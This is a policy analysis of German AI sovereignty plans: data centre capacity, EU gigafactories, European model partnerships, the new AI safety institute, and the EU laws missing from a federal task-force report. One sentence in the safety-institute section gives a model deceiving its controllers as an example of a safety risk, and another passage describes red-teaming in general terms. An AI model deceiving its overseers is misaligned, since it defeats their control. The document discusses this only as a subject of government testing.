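Dependence on China differs from dependence on the United States. A German firm that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. But the firm relies on the developer for new versions, and it would struggle to find out whether the training had left hidden weaknesses in the model. The four lines offer an alternative mainly through the European fallback. If the fallback is much weaker than the free Chinese models, a company that wants to avoid American suppliers may well choose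 a Chinese model.

### Whether Germany can build the data centres in time

The cabinet adopted its data centre strategy on 18 March 2026. The government wants to raise IT capacity from about two gigawatts to more than four by 2030 and to quadruple AI capacity, according to Burtscher's *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (2026), a critical guest article on netzpolitik.org. Adding two gigawatts would require twenty new 100-megawatt sites, or about one every eleven weeks until the end of 2030.

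#### Money and planned sites

Money is probably not the main constraint. If investment stayed at its 2026 level, operators would spend about €94 billion from 2027 to 2030. That is €47 billion for each extra gigawatt, as long as little of it went into replacing old equipment. A gigawatt of AI data centres costs tens of billions, including chips, so the spending would roughly match the cost.

Some large sites are already running or under construction. Wildberger cited Deutsche Telekom's AI factory in Munich as an existing example. The digital division of the Schwarz retail group plans to open a large data centre in Lübbenau, in the eastern state of Brandenburg, at the end of 2027, according to the dpa story in Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel* (2026). Bitkom calls Brandenburg the "shooting star" among German locations, though Hesse is still the largest. Wildberger gave no timetable for individual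 sites at the summit, so it is hard to tell how much of the two gigawatts already has a location.

#### Electricity

Grid connections are the bigger problem. German data centres use as much electricity in 2026 as about 6.5 million households, and the grids can hardly keep up with demand, the Rhein-Zeitung reports. If capacity doubled by 2030 with the same efficiency and utilisation, data centres would need as much as 13 million households. An operator can put up a building in a year or two, but new high-voltage lines and substations usually take much longer. Sites that already have a strong connection will therefore matter most for the 2030 target.

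The government's choice to loosen energy efficiency rules for data centres may also work against its own target. The 2023 law requires new data centres, from July 2026, to have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of at most 1.2. PUE is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by what its computers use, so at 1.2 cooling and everything else add a fifth. Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass a much weaker version of the law in November. Looser rules make a data centre cheaper to build. But where the grid connection is the bottleneck, strict rules give Germany more computing power, because a site with a PUE of 1.2 can run a quarter more computers on the same connection than one with a PUE of 1.5.

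He also points out that operators can meet such rules. More than a third of the data centres that reported their figures already meet future legal requirements for PUE, while another third have a PUE above 1.5. Only 319 of an estimated 2,000 data centres published their data by name in the new federal register, and another 166 reported anonymously. Because three quarters are missing, the register is a poor tool for checking whether capacity has quadrupled.

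#### Permits and public support

The data centre strategy contains 28 measures, including faster grid connections and permits, and the ministries are supposed to start all of them by about March 2027. If a law to speed up permits took effect a year later, an operator who then needed the full two and a half years would have only three months to spare. Whether Germany meets the target therefore depends mostly on projects already in planning, which will benefit least from the new rules. The *Abschlussbericht* of the commission on competition and AI (Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz) had also called for lower energy costs, fewer regulatory hurdles and simpler permits.

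Local resistance seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026) reports a survey in which 66% of people took a positive view of a new data centre where they live, although 88% thought that data centres use too much energy. People may answer differently when a developer proposes a specific site near their home. The cabinet has also passed a reform of the trade tax for data centres. This tax goes mainly to municipalities, so if the reform leaves more of it with the towns that host data centres, their councils will have more reason to approve them.

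#### Enough for what?

The target of quadrupling AI capacity looks attainable if measured in computing power, but if it is measured in electrical power, Germany could narrowly meet or miss it, depending on the grids.

If total IT capacity rises from two to about four gigawatts and the part not used for AI stays constant, quadrupling AI capacity would bring it to only about 2.7 gigawatts. In 2030 Germany would still be short of the 3.4 gigawatts that KIRA considers necessary by the end of 2028 for using AI in all areas, unless total capacity rose well above four gigawatts or operators replaced a lot of older equipment with AI chips. That would leave little capacity for training frontier models, which the European fallback needs.

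### EU support for gigafactories

The EU wants to help with this kind of computing. The European Commission's *Aktionsplan für den KI-Kontinent* ("AI Continent Action Plan", 2025) provides for up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission wants to mobilise €20 billion for them through public-private partnerships. Germany hopes to host at least one.

That is €4 billion for each of the five sites, or about a sixth of what investors put into German data centres in 2026. A gigafactory would therefore add fairly little to Germany's total capacity. It would have 100,000 chips, compared with the 850,000 that KIRA considers necessary for even modest use of AI. However, KIRA counts in older H100 chips, and one newer chip may be as powerful as several of those.

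Who can use the gigafactories will matter more for sovereignty than how many chips they have. A private operator rents its chips to whoever pays most, often a large American company. The public partners in a gigafactory could reserve time for European developers, universities and start-ups, and 100,000 chips in one place are enough to train a very large model. But if a gigafactory has to recover its costs from ordinary customers, as the commission on competition and AI expects in the long run, its operators will also be tempted to rent to the highest bidder.

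All five would probably depend on American chip designs. In October 2026, two weeks before the task force's report appeared, the government agreed with the American chip company Nvidia to work more closely on developing AI. Chancellor Merz and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they wanted to strengthen competitiveness. The agreement is sensible for anyone who wants to build large data centres by 2030, since no European company offers a comparable chip. It also means the most successful part of the plan could increase Germany's dependence on American chips.

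### Cooperation with France and Canada

The government singles out France and Canada as partners for its alternatives to the large AI models. They are obvious choices because France has Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, and Canada has Cohere, which develops language models for companies.

The cooperation with France includes a concrete project, but the project's future is uncertain. Representatives of Germany, France, Mistral and the German software company SAP signed a declaration of intent in Berlin in November 2025. A year later, the Digital Ministry denied that it had withdrawn from an AI project with the two companies, according to a headline on dasTECHNO. The denial does not necessarily mean that the project has progressed. The project would be a good test of the fallback idea because it combines a European model, a German company with many business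 customers and two governments that could buy the result.

The only specific plan for working with Canada that Wildberger mentioned at the summit was to involve Germany's new AI safety institute. That could help both countries test foreign models, but it would not give either a model of its own. To get one, they would have to share computing time, buy models jointly or pay for joint training runs.

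The government also uses the word "European" loosely enough to include Canada. A Canadian model would spread the risk, since a dispute between Berlin and Washington would not automatically affect it. But Canada's economy is closely tied to the United States, and Canadian developers also train on American chips. In a serious dispute, a supplier inside the EU would be safer.

### What a share in three European laboratories would mean

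The target of taking part in at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030 is supposed to secure the fallback in the long run. What Germany would get out of it depends on the kind of share:

- As the host country, it gains jobs and specialists, and its courts and authorities have power over the laboratory.
- As a shareholder, it may be able to stop a sale to a foreign company, provided its stake is large enough or carries special rights.
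- As a supplier of computing power, it can ask for something in return, such as early access.
- As a customer with a right to the weights, it can go on using the models if the laboratory fails or moves away.

The last of these protects German users most directly and may also be the cheapest. A small stake without special rights would count just as much towards the target but give Germany almost no influence. European start-ups often need American investors once they have to raise billions, so the right to block a sale could become important well before 2030.

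Three laboratories is also a lot for the money available. If all of Germany's private AI investment in 2025 had gone to three laboratories, each would have received $1.3 billion. Most of it went elsewhere, so the rest would have to come from public money and other European countries. Three laboratories make sense if they try different things, for example if one trains large general models and two work on new designs. If all three train similar models, they will compete for the same chips and specialists, and Europe may end up with three models that are too weak to serve as a fallback.

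### Sovereignty or a new name for dependence

The Zentrum finds little more than new "Framing" in the first line of action and worries that the other three could serve as a fig leaf that lets everyone feel less bad about continuing as before. It sees relying on American suppliers as a geopolitical risk and as a steady drain of profits and knowledge from Europe, which would do damage even if no American company ever cut anyone off.

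But the critics do not ask Germany to give up American models now. They understand why the government doubts that Europe can produce an equal alternative soon, given the money and talent in the United States and China. They also support the three European lines. The disagreement is about whether the government will pursue them seriously, and the Zentrum expects the funding to show whether it does.

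The government's combination of access and a fallback is a reasonable response to the danger of depending on decisions made abroad. Using only European models would put a country's companies at a disadvantage against competitors with better ones, while using only American models would leave it without an alternative if exports were banned. With both, losing access would be expensive but bearable, and suppliers would have less power over prices because their customers could leave. Having no fallback hurt Germany in 2022, when Russian gas deliveries fell and it had no liquefied gas terminal of its own. A paper printed by the Bundestag takes a similar middle position, arguing that one cannot rely "completely" on individual suppliers from outside Europe.

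This defence works only if the fallback exists and people can switch to it. Access is useful from the first day, whereas the fallback costs money for years before anyone needs it, so a government short of funds will be tempted to put it off. The following evidence would help to decide who is right:

| Evidence | In the government's favour | In the critics' favour |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with American suppliers | Short terms, operation in Germany, a right to move data and applications | Long exclusive contracts, operation from abroad |
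| Federal budget for 2028 | Money for European models and new designs | Money mainly for using existing models |
| Daily work in federal offices | Some core tasks run on European models | European models stay in pilot projects |
| Quality of European models | The distance to the best American models shrinks | It grows, or European developers stop training their own |
| Project with Mistral and SAP | A binding contract with a delivery date | The project ends or stays a declaration |

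The government could also test the fallback by having a ministry switch off its American models for a week and record which tasks its staff could still do. A failed test in 2027 would be embarrassing, but it would leave time to fix the problem.

At the end of 2026, the critics describe the present more accurately. German users can already get American models, while the European fallback and the new designs are mostly plans with dates between 2027 and 2030. Specialised models for industry are the most likely exception, because German companies already own the data. They are also where Germany could gain some leverage over others, if foreign manufacturers came to need German models as much as German offices need American ones.

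## The planned AI safety institute and the role of EU law

German companies and public offices will depend on foreign models for years, so the government needs to know what those models can do, including what damage they could cause. Until the summer of 2026, assessing them was mainly the job of the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency. The government has given that job to an AI safety institute, AISI Deutschland, which opened in Berlin on 31 August.

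The institute can examine models and warn the government about them, but it cannot order an AI company to do anything. The power to give such orders comes from EU law, which the task force's report hardly mentions.

### From a promise in Seoul to the November report

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Germany endorsed a statement in favour of AI safety institutes. On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council decided to set one up, and the task force's first agenda, on 2 July, included the concept for it. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the institute is supposed to bring together the state's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks.

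The dpa-AFX story *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reports that the institute started work without a photo call or ceremony. The Digital and Interior Ministries set it up jointly, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

For now the institute is "virtual", meaning it has no organisation of its own and draws on existing capacity at the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy. Pralle and colleagues explain that the agencies divide the work by the two meanings of *Sicherheit*, with the BSI covering security and the Bundesnetzagentur covering safety. Security problems include a model helping criminals break into a hospital's computers, and safety problems include a model deceiving the people who are supposed to control it.

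The Digital Ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. The institute would then assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as their risks, and share security-relevant findings with business and civil society. Assessing opportunities may make the institute more useful to other ministries, but could also draw it into promoting AI, which would make its warnings less credible. In June, Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) recommended leaving subjects such as competitiveness to other parts of the government, so that politicians could not use the institute for their own purposes.

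The location for the second phase is also undecided. The Saarland offered funding, possibly including the rent for a time, and Bavaria campaigned for Munich. Members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will mostly advise ministries, sometimes at short notice and with classified material. Berlin seems right for such an institute, although it would do less for the Saarland's economy.

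The government told parliament in July 2026 that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form. According to *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a Bundestag news item of 27 October, the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding and wanted to expand it step by step.

A second Bundestag item from the same day, *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), reports that the government sees a need for more research on the safety of powerful AI. It says it is expanding its ability to analyse and assess advanced models independently, and is working towards common safety standards. Independent assessment matters because a government without its own testers has to rely on what the developer or another country chooses to tell it.

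The task force published its report six days later. In it, all the ministries supported expanding the institute, which could help the digital minister in budget talks, but the report added no money.

### How a government tests an AI model

An evaluation usually starts with a specific danger. If the government wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network, testers build a copy of such a network with no connection to the outside world, give the model a goal and record how far it gets. They repeat the test many times, since a model may fail at one attempt and succeed at the next, and compare the results with those of older models and human experts. They may also try to get around the model's safeguards, which is called red-teaming, to see whether an ordinary criminal could do the same.

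The result helps the government decide what to do before attackers have the same tool. If a model can find weaknesses in widely used software that its predecessor could not, the BSI can tell hospitals and power companies to install updates faster. Otherwise, they can keep to their normal schedule.

In 2026, the British AI Security Institute, the model for the German one, evaluated the cyberattack abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The American company Anthropic had delayed its general release because the model could uncover weaknesses in operating systems. Bitkom cites the institute's published account of the evaluation as evidence that such models directly affect Germany's security. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the British institute drew international attention with its extensive tests of Anthropic's technology before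 release.

The British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, an article from CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the German government, by contrast, at first had no access to the model. It therefore had to rely on others' findings to judge a possible threat to German networks.

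The German institute still has to decide which models to test. Pralle and colleagues argue that it should test specialised models as well as general-purpose ones. For instance, a model trained on genetic data could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. But each additional type of model requires its own experts, and a small institute that tries to cover every type will test them all poorly.

### Staff and money

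The British figures in the table come from Bitkom's two papers of June and July 2026 and the article by Pralle and colleagues. The German column shows how little the government had settled by the time the task force reported.

| | British institute | German institute, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | 31 August 2026 |
| Staff | More than 250, including over 100 technical staff | Existing capacity at two agencies; no long-term staffing plan |
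| Yearly budget | £66 million, or about €76 million | No long-term budget |
| Place in government | Part of the ministry for science and technology | Based on two agencies |
| Power to regulate | None | None |

The British budget is about €300,000 per employee. Much of this presumably goes to non-salary costs such as computing and outside research. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the German institute's first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It also wants the government to release the money only as the institute hires top specialists. This condition is sensible because it would prevent the institute from filling posts just to use up its budget.

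By federal standards, €75 million is not much. Bitkom calculates that the government plans to spend a little over €1 billion on AI in 2027, excluding the military, out of a budget of more than €555 billion. An institute the size of Britain's would take about 7% of that AI spending.

Hiring may be harder than securing funding. The best candidates can earn far more at an AI company, and German law generally prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, with its own law. The innovation agency SPRIND already works this way. It can pay above the usual scale for compelling reasons and carry over 30% of its annual federal funds into later years. Parliament would have to grant these freedoms by law because, as Pralle and colleagues point out,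 the company form alone would not provide them.

This would take time, and the institute needs people now. The government could start by hiring a respected technical head. Bitkom considers this the first step because good researchers want to work with other good researchers. In Britain, the prime minister personally helped recruit the first top specialists. Digital minister Wildberger has said he wants "world-class experts", but few are likely to apply while the employer's legal form, budget and permanent location are unknown.

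#### A name and a few posts?

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie worries that the institute could be little more than a name and a few posts pooled virtually at the BSI. This slightly understates what exists, since the Bundesnetzagentur is also involved, but the worry is reasonable because the government had published no plan that would rule out this outcome.

The closest the government has come to answering this criticism is its reply to parliament a week earlier, which promised a step-by-step expansion. The Digital Ministry had also presented the virtual form as a first phase from the start. Starting with existing staff avoids the delay of setting up a new agency, which would have spent its first year looking for offices and writing job descriptions. But the expansion needs targets that outsiders can check, such as the number of technical staff by the end of 2027.

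Pooling existing staff could be a reasonable approach. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* describes how France brought together four existing organisations, with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, without creating a separate legal entity. The article warns that Germany has to work out which evaluations the institute will do instead of another federal agency or the EU. Kevin Baum of CERTAIN, who helped to write an earlier concept for a German institute, likewise warns against building just another centre and adding to fragmentation. A new overlap would also conflict with the government's aim of tackling overlapping programmes through the task force.

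### Access to models before release

The institute has no legal right to see a model before it goes on sale, so access will depend on the developers' goodwill. They have some reasons to cooperate. According to Bitkom, companies let the British institute test unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise. Developers would also much rather learn of a dangerous weakness from a government tester than later from the press.

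OpenAI says in the register of lobbyists that it is campaigning for a German institute and contributing its experience from abroad (*Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts*, Lobbyregister, 5 August 2026). This is encouraging, but it does not commit OpenAI to handing over any particular model. The company also has an interest in a partner that only does research and cannot fine it.

The institute's present structure could discourage developers from sharing information with it. The Bundesnetzagentur coordinates the supervision of AI companies in Germany, and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security. Pralle and colleagues explain that a developer who told the institute in confidence about a flaw in an unreleased model might fear that the Bundesnetzagentur would use this information to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. They suggest that the institute should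 share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about individual developers. That is hard to arrange while the two agencies themselves make up the institute. A separate company with its own staff and computers would solve most of the problem, which is a better argument for the company form than higher salaries.

An American export control order could also prevent a German institute from testing a model, even if the developer wanted it to. In mid-June 2026, the American government issued such an order on Anthropic's leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switched both models off completely at short notice, as Bitkom recounts in its July paper. The order came about two weeks before the letter announcing the task force, and may well be one of the "geopolitical developments" that the letter mentioned.

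The institute needs no one's permission to download models whose weights are public, including the strong Chinese ones, and look for hidden weaknesses in them. It will depend at first on what partner institutes abroad are willing to share about the leading American models. The Digital Ministry said in August that exchanges with the British and French institutes and with the EU's AI Office were already under way.

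### What Bitkom asked for in July 2026

Bitkom's July paper on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) puts the institute into a much larger programme. The association called the task force a first step in the right direction and wanted it, or a similar body, to turn next to the big strategic questions about AGI. It made six requests, and the government's report covers parts of most of them:

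| Bitkom's request | What the government's report offers |
|---|---|
| Much simpler rules for building data centres | A time limit of two and a half years and a target for capacity |
| Better conditions for venture capital | A target for the number of AI start-ups, but no funding decision |
| Easier access to data | Data spaces |
| More federal money and public orders for AI | A target for AI use in federal offices, but no funding decision |
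| More AI specialists | A chapter on talent and simpler immigration |
| More AI expertise in the state | Support from all ministries for expanding the institute |

The ministries had already planned most of these measures, so the overlap does not show that Bitkom influenced the report. They took up the requests that cost little and left the expensive ones undecided. Bitkom considers the planned AI spending for 2027 far too low. It expects the Hightech Agenda's AI measures to have little effect on private investment if their funding, excluding the gigafactories, is only a few hundred million euros a year.

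The request for more expertise also covers the ministries. Bitkom cites British officials who estimate that more than 150 people in their government work on AI policy, in addition to the institute's technical staff. The association thinks this is several times the German number. It gives no German figure, but the task force could easily produce one by having each state secretary count the people working on AI policy in their ministry.

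The plan largely leaves out AGI. AGI may not come, so the government need not base everything on it, but it could have asked one of the working groups what the state would do if unemployment among office workers rose quickly, or if only two countries had the most capable systems.

Bitkom wants Germany to push for changes to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In its survey, 69% of companies said that data protection rules made it harder to train AI models with enough good data. This shows that companies find the rules a burden, but not that the rules are wrong, because the survey did not include the people whose data the companies want. The federal ministries cannot change the regulation by themselves and have to negotiate in Brussels.

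### The EU laws missing from the plan

The Zentrum names three EU laws that could shape the use of AI and that hardly appear in the report, if at all:

- **The AI Act** sets rules for AI systems according to how risky their use is, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It has been in force since August 2024, its duties take effect in stages, and in Germany the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) has taken over the central coordination of supervision.
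- **The Digital Markets Act** forbids the largest digital platforms certain practices that keep competitors out, such as favouring their own services. It is in force, and the European Commission enforces it.
- **The Cloud and AI Development Act** is meant to expand computing capacity in Europe, among other things by making it easier to build data centres. It is still a proposal, so the member states and the European Parliament can change it.

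The report does include the implementation of EU cybersecurity laws, and several of its projects, such as the gigafactories, run under EU schemes. But the Zentrum's criticism is that the report lacks a position on what the government wants to do with the three laws.

#### What Germany has sought on the AI Act

The government has wanted lighter rules, in line with the coalition agreement. In 2026 the EU negotiated changes to the AI Act itself, in a package known as the AI omnibus. Chancellor Merz and Wildberger supported merging two lists in the law's first annex, according to *Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!* (2026), a letter from BVDW and eco, two associations of internet and digital companies.

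The AI Act has two lists of products that already have their own EU safety laws. For products on the first list, including machinery and medical devices, the Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems apply in addition to the product law. For those on the second, including cars and aircraft, the EU works such requirements into the product laws instead. Moving machinery to the second list would matter a great deal to German industry, because a company that builds AI-controlled robots would have to follow one law instead of two.

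The company would save money and might bring its robot to market sooner. The risk is a gap in protection, because requirements for AI first have to be written into each product law. Until they are written, there might be no check on whether the robot's software reliably recognises a worker's hand. Whether the merger is a good idea therefore depends on how quickly these requirements are added.

The associations wanted the government to go further. They asked for a twelve-month transition period for the duty to label AI-generated content, and for fewer entries in the EU's register of high-risk systems. They supported a ban on using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, as long as developers were not liable for misuse by others. In their view, the talks had so far brought neither noticeable simplification nor more legal certainty. Their letter dates from 23 April, and the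 European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in early May.

The government has also tried to keep supervision simple within Germany. Companies mostly deal with the authorities that already supervise them, such as the financial regulator BaFin for banks. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises products that previously had no supervisory authority, and the Länder can transfer their own supervision of AI systems to it.

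#### Whether the plan should have covered EU law

There are fair reasons for leaving it out. The July letter asked the task force to align the federal government's own measures, and no ministry can change EU law through a German report. One ministry has been responsible for the AI Act since 2025. Publishing detailed wishes would also give away part of the government's negotiating position. Thirteen weeks would hardly have been enough to settle the differences between, for example, the Digital Ministry, which wants fewer rules, and the Labour Ministry, which wants to protect employees.

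But a task force of all the ministries is well suited to resolving those differences. Each time Germany abstained on an EU digital law, it left the decision to other countries. The state secretaries were already meeting, and a common position on EU law would have needed no extra funding.

Several of the plan's goals also depend on these laws. The government wants Germany to lead in industrial AI and robotics, where the question of the two lists decides how many sets of rules a manufacturer has to follow. It also wants to depend less on American suppliers, and the Digital Markets Act is one of the few tools that can stop a dominant company from tying customers to its products. The proposed law on cloud and AI could make the target for data centres easier or harder to meet. It would have been reasonable to expect the plan to include a page on which laws help these goals, which hinder them and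 which ministry is responsible, though not a full negotiating position.

The EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and enforce the AI Act, whereas the German institute can only ask for access. If a developer refused to let the institute test a dangerous model, the government would need the AI Office's help. It would be in a weak position to ask for strict enforcement if it had spent the previous year pressing for lighter rules. The government could consistently seek both less paperwork for makers of machines and strict checks on the few most capable models, but the ministries would have to agree on that distinction and state it in Brussels.

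The state secretaries could still settle Germany's position on the Cloud and AI Development Act before the vote. The act concerns at least the Digital, Economy and Research Ministries, so they could put it on the agenda of their next quarterly meeting.
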